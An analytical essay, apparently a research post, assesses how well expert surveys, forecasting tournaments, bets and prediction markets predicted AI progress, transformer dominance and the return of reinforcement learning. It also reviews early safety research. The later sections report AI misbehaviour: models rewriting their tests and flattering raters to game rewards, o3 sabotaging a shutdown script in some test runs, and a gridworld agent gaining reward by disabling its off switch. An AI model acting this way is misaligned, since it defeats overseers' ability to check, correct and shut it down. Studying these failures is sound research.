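Respondents also favoured symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logical relationships instead of patterns learned from data. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. They amounted to about 160 people, or a third of the sample, because AAAI let respondents choose their topics and only slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. News coverage nevertheless presented this as the view of most researchers.

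It is also unclear what the respondents meant by a percentage of symbolic techniques, which could be a share of the code, the computing or the decisions. *Scientific American*'s *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, first published in *Nature*, counts computer languages such as Python as symbolic, and describes systems in which a language model turns a problem into Python code and runs it. By that definition, every coding agent is already partly symbolic. A stricter definition counts only rules that people write by hand and build in. Richard Sutton, whose 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* influenced the scaling statement in the 2022 survey, had the stricter definition in mind when he told *Nature* that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

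Mathematics offers a rough test of how much AI reasoning depends on symbolic methods. In July 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with systems that relied on a formal proof language and a symbolic geometry engine. In July 2025, four months after AAAI published its report, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with language models that worked in ordinary language. Results improved even as the symbolic share fell. Olympiad problems involve only a narrow kind of reasoning, but it is the kind where symbolic methods should help most.

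### What "current approaches" leaves open

The 76% figure is harder to judge, because respondents could have understood "current approaches" in very different ways. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the current paradigm as training a large base model and then adding further training, extra computation at the time of answering, and scaffolding. Saying that all of this wouldn't scale to AGI is a much bolder claim than saying that a bigger network trained on more text wouldn't. Someone who meant only the bigger network could regard the reasoning models and agents of 2026 as proof that something else was needed. Reasoning models appeared while the panel was working. OpenAI released o1, its first, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The networks inside these models were much like earlier ones, but they were trained differently.

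The Decoder's headline narrowed the question further, to language models.

The main problem for safety research is that the 76% probably includes people with opposite expectations. One respondent might answer "unlikely" because they think AGI needs a new kind of network, and expect somebody to build it within ten years. That respondent would want safety researchers to prepare for unfamiliar architectures. Another might answer "unlikely" because they expect progress to stall and companies to keep selling today's designs for decades, and would want safety researchers to concentrate on transformers.

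The question also had no date, and AGI has no agreed definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) show how much the definition can affect forecasts. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Even with the definition held fixed, changing the framing moved estimates by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data, so clearer definitions wouldn't remove all disagreement.

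### How experts did on precise questions

We can check whether vague wording caused the errors by looking at forecasts on precisely worded questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, so it began while the NLP survey was still open. The 169 participants were a mix of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Among other things, they predicted how well AI would do on particular tests by particular dates.

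The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
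| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These numbers seem to be the chances the forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the real one. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on that measure, so the numbers are less bad than they look. Both groups were still well below 50%, and they consistently underestimated progress. The same people were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

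Across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was no sign that even the median beat this rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and others, and the pattern has continued. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, years ahead of the forecast. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader pointed out that the four previous leaders had solved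 one each but three different problems between them, which makes the jump less dramatic, though the forecast was still far off.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similar case. Participants forecast the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model scored 3.1 hours.

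### Was it the sample or the wording?

The 2022 sample was small and academic, but that probably doesn't explain the gap between the 17% of respondents who agreed with the scaling statement and the 47% that respondents guessed. If respondents in industry agreed twice as often as everyone else, the overall 17% would imply about 28% agreement in industry, still far below 47%. Correcting for nationality might even lower overall agreement. Americans were overrepresented, and 61% of them thought that language models could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans. People who held that view were also more likely to believe in scaling.

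The tournament and the panel drew on quite different people, including some chosen for their accuracy, but these forecasters also underestimated progress. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on the AI questions. Sampling could still matter in a way these comparisons would not detect, because the few hundred people who decided what to build at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would barely show up in any of the samples, even if they had all replied.

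Vague wording doesn't explain the underestimates either, since they appear on questions with exact scores and dates. Vagueness keeps a forecast from being marked wrong, so we can't tell whether the NLP and AAAI respondents were as far off as the tournament's forecasters or right about everything they meant. Better wording would have let us find out, but it probably wouldn't have made their forecasts more accurate.

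A more likely cause is that people gave too little weight to trends that were already visible. Simple extrapolation did well, which fits this explanation, but that result covers all 38 questions, most of which weren't about AI. Language models were also harder to forecast because small experiments understated the transformer's advantage. None of this shows that the forecasters were wrong about architecture, since someone could have known that a transformer would produce the MATH scores and still have been badly surprised by them.

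Questions about other people's beliefs bring a separate risk of error. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has forecast whether most panelists will *agree* that AI has reached some level. This is a practical way to resolve a question that has no objective test, but the answer is a prediction about opinion. The institute reported one such result as the panelists' own forecast about AI, and corrected both its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics noticed.

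In 2022, a safety researcher who wrongly guessed that half the field believed in scaling would have taken large transformers more seriously than one who knew the true figure was 17%, and would have been better served by the mistake. This was partly luck, but companies were also already betting on scale, and respondents knew that companies would set the direction. In the same survey, 82% expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years. The views of researchers in general about what would be necessary had little bearing on what a handful of firms would deploy.

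Surveys still rarely ask about deployment. In 2026, the closest question was in the institute's spring survey, which asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the published highlights don't include the answers. *From AGI to ASI* expresses doubt that such questions can tell us much, and calls forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous" because nobody knows what computing or data a new paradigm would need. That objection is fair for forecasts about 2040, but weaker for a question about whether the leading model two years from now will still use full attention.

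## Bets and prediction markets on the transformer

Several public bets and forecasting questions are essentially about whether the transformer will still lead on a given date. Unlike most of the survey questions, they have deadlines and probabilities, so we can score them. Two of the deadlines passed around the end of 2025, and another falls on 1 January 2027.

### The wager between Frankle and Rush

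The best-known bet is between Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, and Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing", and Rush bet against it. Manifold's market *Is attention all you need?* reproduces their proposition.

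Rush knew transformers well. He had written *The Annotated Transformer*, a popular guide to the 2017 paper with working code, and he worked at Hugging Face, a company best known for its library of transformer models. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, he gave two reasons for the bet. A new recurrent design called S4 was doing well on some tasks. He had also prepared a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, and had concluded, rather gloomily, that nothing important about their core structure had. He hoped somebody in a small lab would come up with something new.

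At the time of that interview, in October 2022, Rush already expected to lose the bet. Anyone training a very large model has to secure computing power and build the systems years ahead, so he thought developers would avoid major changes even if a better design existed. Chipmakers would then build the transformer into their hardware, which would make alternatives even harder to explore.

Frankle argued from history, pointing out in Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*, recorded in 2023, that convolutional networks were still in use and that recurrent ones had lasted for decades. "I can't wait to collect from Sasha on that bet," he said. His colleague Abhinav Venigalla replied that a lot depended on what counts as attention. Frankle accepted that he might need Rush to be generous if something that only resembled attention took over.

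With less than a month to go, Frankle looks almost certain to win. A Metaculus question on whether transformer models will lead most language benchmarks on the same date stood at 98% on 9 November 2026. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a guide for people choosing a language model, sorts the options into a taxonomy of transformer architectures. The remaining doubt is mostly about definitions and disclosure. The companies with the best models don't publish their networks, and Kimi K3, whose network anyone can inspect, is slightly behind them and only about a quarter full attention.

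### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Metaculus is a website where forecasters state probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast. Manifold is a market where traders buy yes or no shares with play money, and the price serves as the probability.

In July 2020, two months after GPT-3, Matthew Barnett posted *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* on Metaculus, which asks about language modelling in December 2025. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* has nearly the same deadline and a more explicit resolution rule. The market resolves to no only if the best model differs from a transformer at least as much as transformers differ from RNNs, and to yes if the comparison is too close to call.

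The answer to both appears to be yes. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes classic transformers as still the state of the art across text and code, and lists a dozen open-weight examples from late 2024 and 2025. He also classifies GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 as classic transformers, though he must be relying largely on inference because their makers disclose so little. The Brier scores below take yes as the outcome.

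| Forecast | Date | Probability | Participants | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 20 October 2024 | 85% | 61 | 0.0225 |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 87% | 62 | 0.0169 |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | 90% | 65 | 0.0100 |
| Metaculus | 3 November 2025 | 94% | 66 | 0.0036 |
| Manifold | 15 December 2024 | 68% | 55 | 0.1024 |
| Manifold | 14 December 2025 | 97% | 70 | 0.0009 |

These scores are good, and they improve with time. But a forecast of this kind should rise even if nobody learns anything, because each month without a change leaves less time for one. Suppose the risk of a change is the same every day. If the chance of no change over D days is p, the chance of no change over the last d of them is p^(d/D). Manifold's 68% forecast covered 383 days, and 19 were left on 14 December 2025. The formula gives 0.68^(19/383), or 98%, so the passage of time alone explains the rise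 to 97%.

The same calculation for Metaculus turns the 85% forecast from October 2024 into 99% by 3 November 2025, but the actual forecast was 94%. Perhaps some forecasters hadn't updated their predictions, or were worried about how the question would resolve.

### Why two crowds disagreed about 2027

Two groups gave very different answers to the question for 1 January 2027. The Metaculus forecast was 72% in October 2024, with only 13 forecasters, and 98% a year later. If the risk per year had stayed constant, the passing of that year would have raised the forecast only to about 84%, so these forecasters had become more confident. The Manifold market that mirrors the Frankle and Rush wager stood at 56% on 17 August 2025 and 64% on 19 April 2026.

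Wording can't explain much of this. The two headline questions are almost the same, and the wager's "Transformer-like" is if anything broader than Metaculus' "transformer models", which should make yes more likely on Manifold. Traders could still have worried about how Frankle and Rush would settle a borderline case. One asked whether hybrids such as Jamba, which mixes attention with another kind of layer, would count, and got no clear answer. Another, who had spoken to Rush, reported that a mixture of experts would count if the experts were transformers.

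That worry probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If traders agreed with Metaculus that the chance was 98% under a sensible reading, a price of 64% would mean they saw a 35% chance that the bettors would then settle on a stranger reading and call it no (0.98 × 0.65 ≈ 0.64). That seems far too high when the person who would benefit has said he expects to lose.

Thin trading is a better explanation. In the eight months between those two prices, the market gained three traders and about 2,000 units of play money in volume. If the risk had stayed constant, the passage of time alone would have lifted the price from 56% to 74% by April, but the actual price fell short of that. Anyone who was sure of yes could have bought at 64% and made a 56% profit within nine months. Somebody probably would have done so with real money, but few people bother for play money.

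Smaller Manifold markets are also hard to reconcile with one another. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* stood at 80% for January 2027 under a narrow definition that counts state-space and diffusion models as new architectures. The wager has a looser definition and the same date, so its probability should have been at least as high. But the narrower market had only four traders, so its price is weak evidence too.

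There is little sign of real disagreement about the technology. Only one trader on the wager market explained a change of mind. They had sold a "no" position because they expected researchers to largely abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. Metaculus' 98% is the more believable figure, although it comes from just 20 people.

### What developers now put inside their models

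Developers have changed the transformer's internals considerably while forecasters argued about whether it would survive. The changes fall into several groups, and some give much more reason than others to stop calling the resulting model a transformer.

A mixture of experts, which K3 uses in nearly every layer, changes which parameters process each token. It doesn't change attention, so almost nobody thinks it stops a model from being a transformer.

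Sparse attention keeps the attention calculation but applies it to fewer tokens. *The Post-Transformer Era* gives the example of DeepSeek 3.2, which learns which earlier tokens to ignore. A small scoring module picks at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, so at position 100,000 the main calculation covers about 2% of the preceding text. The scoring module still has to scan all the earlier tokens, but this takes little compute.

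Linear attention changes the calculation itself. In ordinary attention, each token t has a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t, which are all lists of numbers. The network compares queries with keys, and a function called softmax turns the results into the weights for averaging the values. As Dan Fu of the company Together AI explained in a talk published by Latent Space (2024), leaving out the softmax lets the computer do the multiplications in a different order. The output becomes

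y_t = Σ (k_s · q_t) v_s = S_t q_t, where S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

The sum runs over all tokens s up to t. S_t is a fixed-size memory, which keeps the work in linear attention from growing quadratically with sequence length. Early versions, from around 2020, produced poor results and were often slower in practice because they didn't suit the chips.

State-space models come from the mathematics that engineers use to describe systems changing over time. They also carry a fixed-size memory:

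h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t, y_t = C h_t

Here x_t is the input, h_t the memory and y_t the output. A controls how the memory fades, B what enters it and C what comes out. In S4, the design that inspired Rush's bet, A, B and C stay fixed for the whole text, which lets the computer process all positions together during training. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao released in December 2023, makes B and C depend on the current token, so the model can learn what to store and what to skip.

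All these fixed-size memories are weak at exact recall. Interconnects' *State-space LLMs* (2023) cites an experiment on retrieving associated items from earlier in a text, in which an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a convolutional one with 1.4 billion. Another experiment, included with Fu's talk, gave 16 recurrent models the same context twice. Their scores on six tasks rose by an average of 11 points, presumably because the models could better select what to keep on the second reading. The AI Field Guide's *Under the Hood* (2026) finds Mamba competitive with transformers of similar size on many language tasks but still sometimes weaker at precise long-range recall.

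This is why hybrids such as K3 keep some full attention. Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model from 2024, uses attention in one layer out of eight and Mamba in the rest. This mix keeps the model small enough to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip.

A diffusion language model starts with a passage of blanks or noise and fills in or corrects many positions at once over several passes. This can be much faster than writing one token after another, as ordinary language models do. Google showed an experimental diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. The network inside such a model is often still a transformer, as in LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

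### One developer went back and another moved on

The Chinese company MiniMax tried linear attention at large scale and then gave it up. Its MiniMax-01, released in January 2025 with 456 billion parameters, used a form called lightning attention in seven of every eight layers. Its M2, released that October, used full attention throughout, and Raschka lists it among the classic transformers. The company said small hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks, but larger ones were worse at multi-step reasoning. The software for running linear attention efficiently was also less mature.

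Moonshot, by contrast, moved toward linear attention. Raschka's list of classic transformers includes its Kimi K2 from July 2025, but a year later K3 used linear attention in most of its layers. Unlike the simple sum above, Moonshot's version can fade and overwrite old entries in the memory. So MiniMax seems to have rejected one method at one time, rather than linear attention in general.

Small experiments understated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, while at MiniMax they made the newer architecture look better than it was. In both cases, the benchmarks that researchers could run with little compute poorly predicted what a large developer would choose.

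### How the definition decides the result

Four Manifold markets define the survival of the transformer in four different ways:

- **Major shift.** The 2026 market described above counts a model as new only if it is as far from the transformer as the transformer was from RNNs.
- **Mostly attention.** Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer* requires attention to do most of the work of passing information between tokens. Linear attention counts as attention, but state-space layers don't.
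- **Slight modification.** The narrow market requires the best model to be recognisable as an improved version of the language models of 2024.
- **Attention core.** Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* requires self-attention somewhere in the core, and allows added recurrent layers, sparse attention and text that doesn't come out one token at a time.

The table applies each definition to a type of system. The verdicts are judgements, since no market has ruled on these cases.

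| If the best model were... | Major shift | Mostly attention | Slight modification | Attention core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, like DeepSeek 3.2 | Transformer | Transformer | Transformer | Transformer |
| A hybrid like K3 | Transformer | Transformer | Unclear | Transformer |
| A hybrid like Jamba | Probably transformer | New | Unclear | Transformer |
| A diffusion model with a transformer inside | Unclear | Transformer | New | Transformer |
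| Mamba alone | New | New | New | New |

Only the top and bottom rows have the same answer under every definition. Developers have been moving towards the systems in the middle rows.

The "mostly attention" rule looks the most precise, but it relies on a distinction that barely exists in the mathematics. The linear attention formula is itself a recurrent update. Rush has made the same point in a puzzle that Interconnects quotes: "Linear Attention is a Linear RNN, but not vice versa." If we multiply the old memory by a fading factor a_t at each step, the update becomes

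S_t = a_t S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

This is essentially the update in Mamba-2, the 2024 successor to Mamba. A developer could describe the same layer as linear attention with fading or as a state-space model, and the market would resolve in opposite ways depending on the description. RWKV is another example, because the rule lists it among the state-space designs but its developers say they can write it as either a transformer or an RNN.

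A rule based on what the layers do would avoid this problem. It could measure the share of layers that keep a separate entry for every token they may need to use. That share is 100% for an ordinary transformer, 26% for K3, about 12% for Jamba and zero for Mamba. DeepSeek 3.2 would still score 100%, because it keeps all the entries even though it reads only some of them.

A safety researcher would also learn more from that number than from a yes or no. If a model like K3 were the best in the world on 1 January 2027, Frankle would win the bet, but interpretability methods designed for full-attention heads would apply directly to only 24 of the model's 93 layers. A diffusion model might use an entirely familiar network, but a monitor that checks text as the model writes it, from left to right, would need a new design.

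Some forecasts seem to conflict only because they use different definitions. Manifold's market *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* stood at 27% in April 2026. Under its rules, "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" counts as new, provided the model is also significantly better than earlier ones in some important way. A successful hybrid could therefore resolve that market to yes and still win Frankle the bet.

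### How much skill it takes to bet on the incumbent

A forecaster who knows nothing about AI can get surprisingly far on this topic. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott suggested a rule in 1993 for estimating how long something will last from its age alone. It assumes that we are looking at a random moment in the thing's lifetime. If it has already lasted s years, the chance that it lasts at least k more is

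s / (s + k)

If the transformer became the leading design for language in mid-2018, it had led for about 6.3 years by October 2024. The rule then gives an 85% chance of it lasting until December 2025 and 74% until January 2027. The Metaculus forecasts at the time were 85% and 72%. The starting date is debatable, but counting from GPT-3 in May 2020 still gives 80% for December 2025. For Manifold's market in December 2024, the rule gives 86%, which has a Brier score of 0.02, a fifth of the score for the traders' 68%.

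A formula with one input would have scored just as well, so the good scores in 2024 are no evidence that forecasters understood architectures, though they may well have. *AI Horizon Scanning*, a November 2024 white paper for the engineering standards body IEEE-SA, found that no fundamentally different replacement for the transformer was "visible on the horizon". This expert confirmation is useful, but it wouldn't have improved the forecast much.

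The later forecasts for 2027 provide better evidence of skill. In November 2025, the rule gave 86% and Metaculus gave 98%, which will score 0.02 and 0.0004 if the answer is yes. The forecasters had good reason to go higher than the rule, because Rush's point about planning becomes stronger as the deadline approaches. A design that would lead 14 months later probably had to be in large-scale testing already, and there was no sign of one that would fall outside the wager's loose definition.

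The rule gives the transformer almost exactly a 50% chance of still leading at the wager's deadline, as judged in October 2022, when it had led for a little over four years and had a little over four to go. Even odds were therefore fair based on age alone. Rush already expected to lose because of how companies plan large training runs, and this was arguably the most skilful forecast either man made.

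But all of these questions depend on a single fact, so several good scores amount to roughly one success. Scores from years without a change are also weak evidence of how a forecaster would do in the year of a change. Suppose one forecaster gives the incumbent 97% every year for ten years, while another gives it 80% for nine years and then, after seeing something new, 40%. Over the first nine years, the first forecaster looks much better, with an average Brier score of 0.0009 against 0.04 (lower is better). If the incumbent falls in the tenth year, the first forecaster's ten-year average is 0.095 and the second's is 0.052.

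Naming the transformer's successor is harder still. When the hosts of Latent Space asked Frankle what would replace the transformer if he lost, he replied, "If I knew that I'd be working on it." Later that year, Latent Space's *RWKV* called the RWKV architecture the most significant challenger to emerge in 2023. In February 2025, Manifold's *Will a lab train a &gt;=1e26 FLOP state space model* gave a 16% chance that someone would train a state-space model with at least 10²⁶ operations, then a frontier-scale training run, by the end of that year. No developer announced one. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as betting that there is another architecture to find that would be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, but Altman doesn't say which architecture or when.

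Nathan Lambert probably made the most useful forecast of the period, in Interconnects in December 2023. He expected a range of language model architectures, suited to different tasks, within two to four years. He did not expect anything to replace attention soon in the GPT and Gemini models, because companies had invested so much in hardware and software for it. Hybrids did spread among open-weight models within that time, though with less specialisation by task so far than Lambert had imagined. None of the alternatives replaced the transformer, but close relatives of S4, RWKV and Mamba now make up three quarters of K3's layers.

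## The decline and return of reinforcement learning

The bets on the transformer concerned only the network, but researchers also made predictions about training. In the second half of the 2010s, many expected advanced AI to be an agent trained mainly by reward. That prediction looked wrong for about five years, and since late 2024 it has looked partly right. Much early safety research depended on it, so we can check how well that research has held up.

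### What researchers expected from 2015 to 2019

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. David Silver, who led the project, gave a tutorial that year that included the formula "AI = RL + DL", meaning reinforcement learning plus deep learning. In December, OpenAI released Universe, software that let agents practise on games and websites. OpenAI hoped this would produce general problem-solvers.

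Safety researchers made similar plans. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed the growing promise of RL first among three trends that made its subject more urgent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites the view that RL was the closest thing available for reasoning about AGI. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test levels for RL agents, assumed that such agents were getting closer to deployment in open-ended settings.

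These statements come from people who had already chosen to work on RL, so they are weaker evidence about the rest of the field. OpenAI's use of computing is stronger evidence. In June 2018 it announced GPT-1 and, two weeks later, OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the video game Dota 2. By the time OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019, OpenAI had used roughly 800 times as much computing on it as on GPT-1. The Dota agents also used an LSTM.

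Yann LeCun disagreed. In a conference talk in December 2016, he compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning (learning from data that nobody has labelled) was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and RL was the cherry. His argument was about information. A reward is one number that arrives now and then, whereas a system that predicts missing parts of its data can check itself against all of it. If an attempt at a task passes with probability q and otherwise fails, the result conveys on average at most

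H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

A pass-or-fail result gives one bit of information on average when the chance of passing is a half, but only about 0.0015 bits when it is one in 10,000. An untrained network almost never passes a hard task by luck, so it learns almost nothing per attempt. This is a good reason to do unsupervised learning first.

AlphaGo had done something similar. It learned to imitate human moves from about 30 million positions before it improved by playing against itself. But in October 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, unlike most useful work, but someone following the evidence at the time could reasonably have concluded that imitation was unnecessary.

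### Human feedback, from Atari to chatbots

GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned by predicting text, without any RL. RL then returned through a method that its inventors had tested on very different systems. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The agents started from scratch. People compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the model's total scores for two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

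P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

A one-point lead in predicted score means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means 88%. With 700 comparisons, agents trained on these predicted scores nearly matched ordinary RL on the robot tasks. With 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write down. Those 900 comparisons took less than an hour of human time.

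Nobody deployed the Atari-playing agents, and a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), used the same games. But the formula works as well for two written answers as for two clips. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2022, it did the same with GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, and Google used it for Gemini. The first Gemini report, *Gemini: a family of highly capable multimodal models*, places RL from human feedback in the instruction-tuning stage.

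The method's weakness transferred too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, instead of throughout, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong without trying to score any, and kept up endless rallies. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the same effect in language models. If d is a measure of how far RL has moved a model from its starting point, the true quality of its answers, compared with the start, roughly follows

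quality = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Quality rises, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls, even as the reward model's score keeps going up. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, give the flattery of some OpenAI chat models as a recent example of such over-optimisation.

This is the clearest success among the early safety papers, but it isn't independent evidence of good forecasting. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, three of the six authors, later worked on language models at OpenAI. They helped transfer the method to those models, and might have succeeded with a somewhat different method.

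### Checkable answers

Learning from human feedback was a finishing step in training language models. For the largest InstructGPT model, the RL stage took about 1.6% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that learning from human feedback was "just barely RL". He argued that chatbots were trained to satisfy a rough imitation of human preferences, whereas AlphaGo was trained to win at Go.

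OpenAI released o1 five weeks later. It had learned to reason at length through RL, and its scores on competition mathematics kept rising with more RL training. DeepSeek showed that a simple method could work by training its pretrained V3 model with RL on problems whose answers a program could check, with no worked solutions to imitate. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored over 70% on a hard American mathematics contest, up from 15.6% before this training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this work because it expected large-scale RL to exploit their errors, the same problem seen with Pong.

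Developers rarely say how much RL they use, but the few public figures show how its weight has changed.

| System | Date | RL compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | April 2019 | RL only |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | No RL |
| InstructGPT, largest model | January 2022 | 1.6% of the computing |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 5% of the cost |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Roughly equal computing, according to xAI |

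In 2026, RL is central to how developers build models that reason and act, judging by Kimi K3's 51 million sandboxes. RL hasn't replaced the other training stages. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists RL on theorem-proving and multi-step problems alongside human preference data and ordinary examples. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* credits Gemini's safety behaviour to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers.

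LeCun was right about the order of the training stages, although he expected video to matter more than text and later became a prominent critic of language models. Whether he was right that RL would play a small role depends on whether we measure information or compute. RL may still supply a small share of the information in a frontier model, because a model can write thousands of tokens and receive only a single pass or fail. But because of that inefficiency, RL can use as much compute as pretraining.

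### The cleaning robot's problems

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their concerns with a hypothetical robot that cleans an office. It might knock over a vase to save time, or disable its vision so that it sees no mess. It might need more human checking than is practical, put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting, or carry habits from the office into a factory, where they are dangerous. They assumed an RL agent or a system trained on labelled examples, but expected other kinds of AI to have similar problems.

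No such robot became a frontier system, and the five problems apply to language models to different degrees. The shortage of human checking became more important because people now have to judge long programs and proofs. Dangerous exploration became less urgent, at least during training, because a language model can make its mistakes in a sandbox. Side effects are still a concern, as K3's unexpected decisions on users' behalf show. But the remedies that Amodei and colleagues considered often required measuring how much an agent had changed its surroundings. Such a measure was already hard to define for an office, and there is no obvious one for someone's emails and files.

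The discussion of reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has held up better than the rest of the paper. The paper predicted that a capable agent could tamper with whatever computes its reward, as a coding model does when it rewrites its tests. It also predicted that a learned reward would contain errors for an agent to exploit, as a chatbot does when it flatters its raters. It suggested deliberately adding "trip wires", weaknesses that an agent could exploit but shouldn't, so that developers would notice if it did. Much of today's testing for reward gaming works this way.

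### The off switch

Orseau and Armstrong studied a narrower problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human has to shut the robot down and bring it in. On a simple average, going outside is then worth only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to go outside. The shutdowns would also give the robot a reason to disable its off switch if it could.

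Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Both of the algorithms they compared estimate the value Q of an action from the reward r and the value of what comes next, discounted by a factor γ:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(next state, any action)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(next state, the action actually taken)

If a human overrides the next action, Sarsa includes the override in its estimate, but Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, including a finite number of situations and enough exploration, and that Sarsa needs a small change to be safely interruptible too.

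*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) pointed out that policy-gradient methods, which directly make successful actions more likely, have the same defect as Sarsa, though a simple change can sometimes fix it. The proof that Q-learning needs no change covers a branch of RL that was prominent in 2016, when DeepMind's Atari-playing systems used it, but developers mostly use policy-gradient methods to train language models.

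The setting also changed. Orseau and Armstrong worried about an agent that learns while people interrupt it, but a deployed language model usually doesn't learn during a conversation. If a user stops it, the interruption affects the model only if the developer later trains on that session.

The broader worry that AI systems might resist being shut down remains. In 2025, the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 some problems to work through and told it to allow itself to be shut down while doing so. o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, and the 2016 theorem provides no way to prevent this.

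### Old tests on new models

Leike and colleagues built a set of worlds no larger than ten squares by ten to test several such problems. Each has a visible reward, which the agent learns from, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designers want. In the off-switch world, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the worlds, gives the length of the direct route as 8 steps. That route crosses a square that freezes the agent half the time, and an agent that stays frozen for the rest of a 100-step episode scores about −100. The direct route therefore earns about 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 100, or −29, on average. A 12-step detour to a button that disables the freezing always earns 38. Pressing the button therefore gives a higher visible reward on average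 but a lower hidden score.

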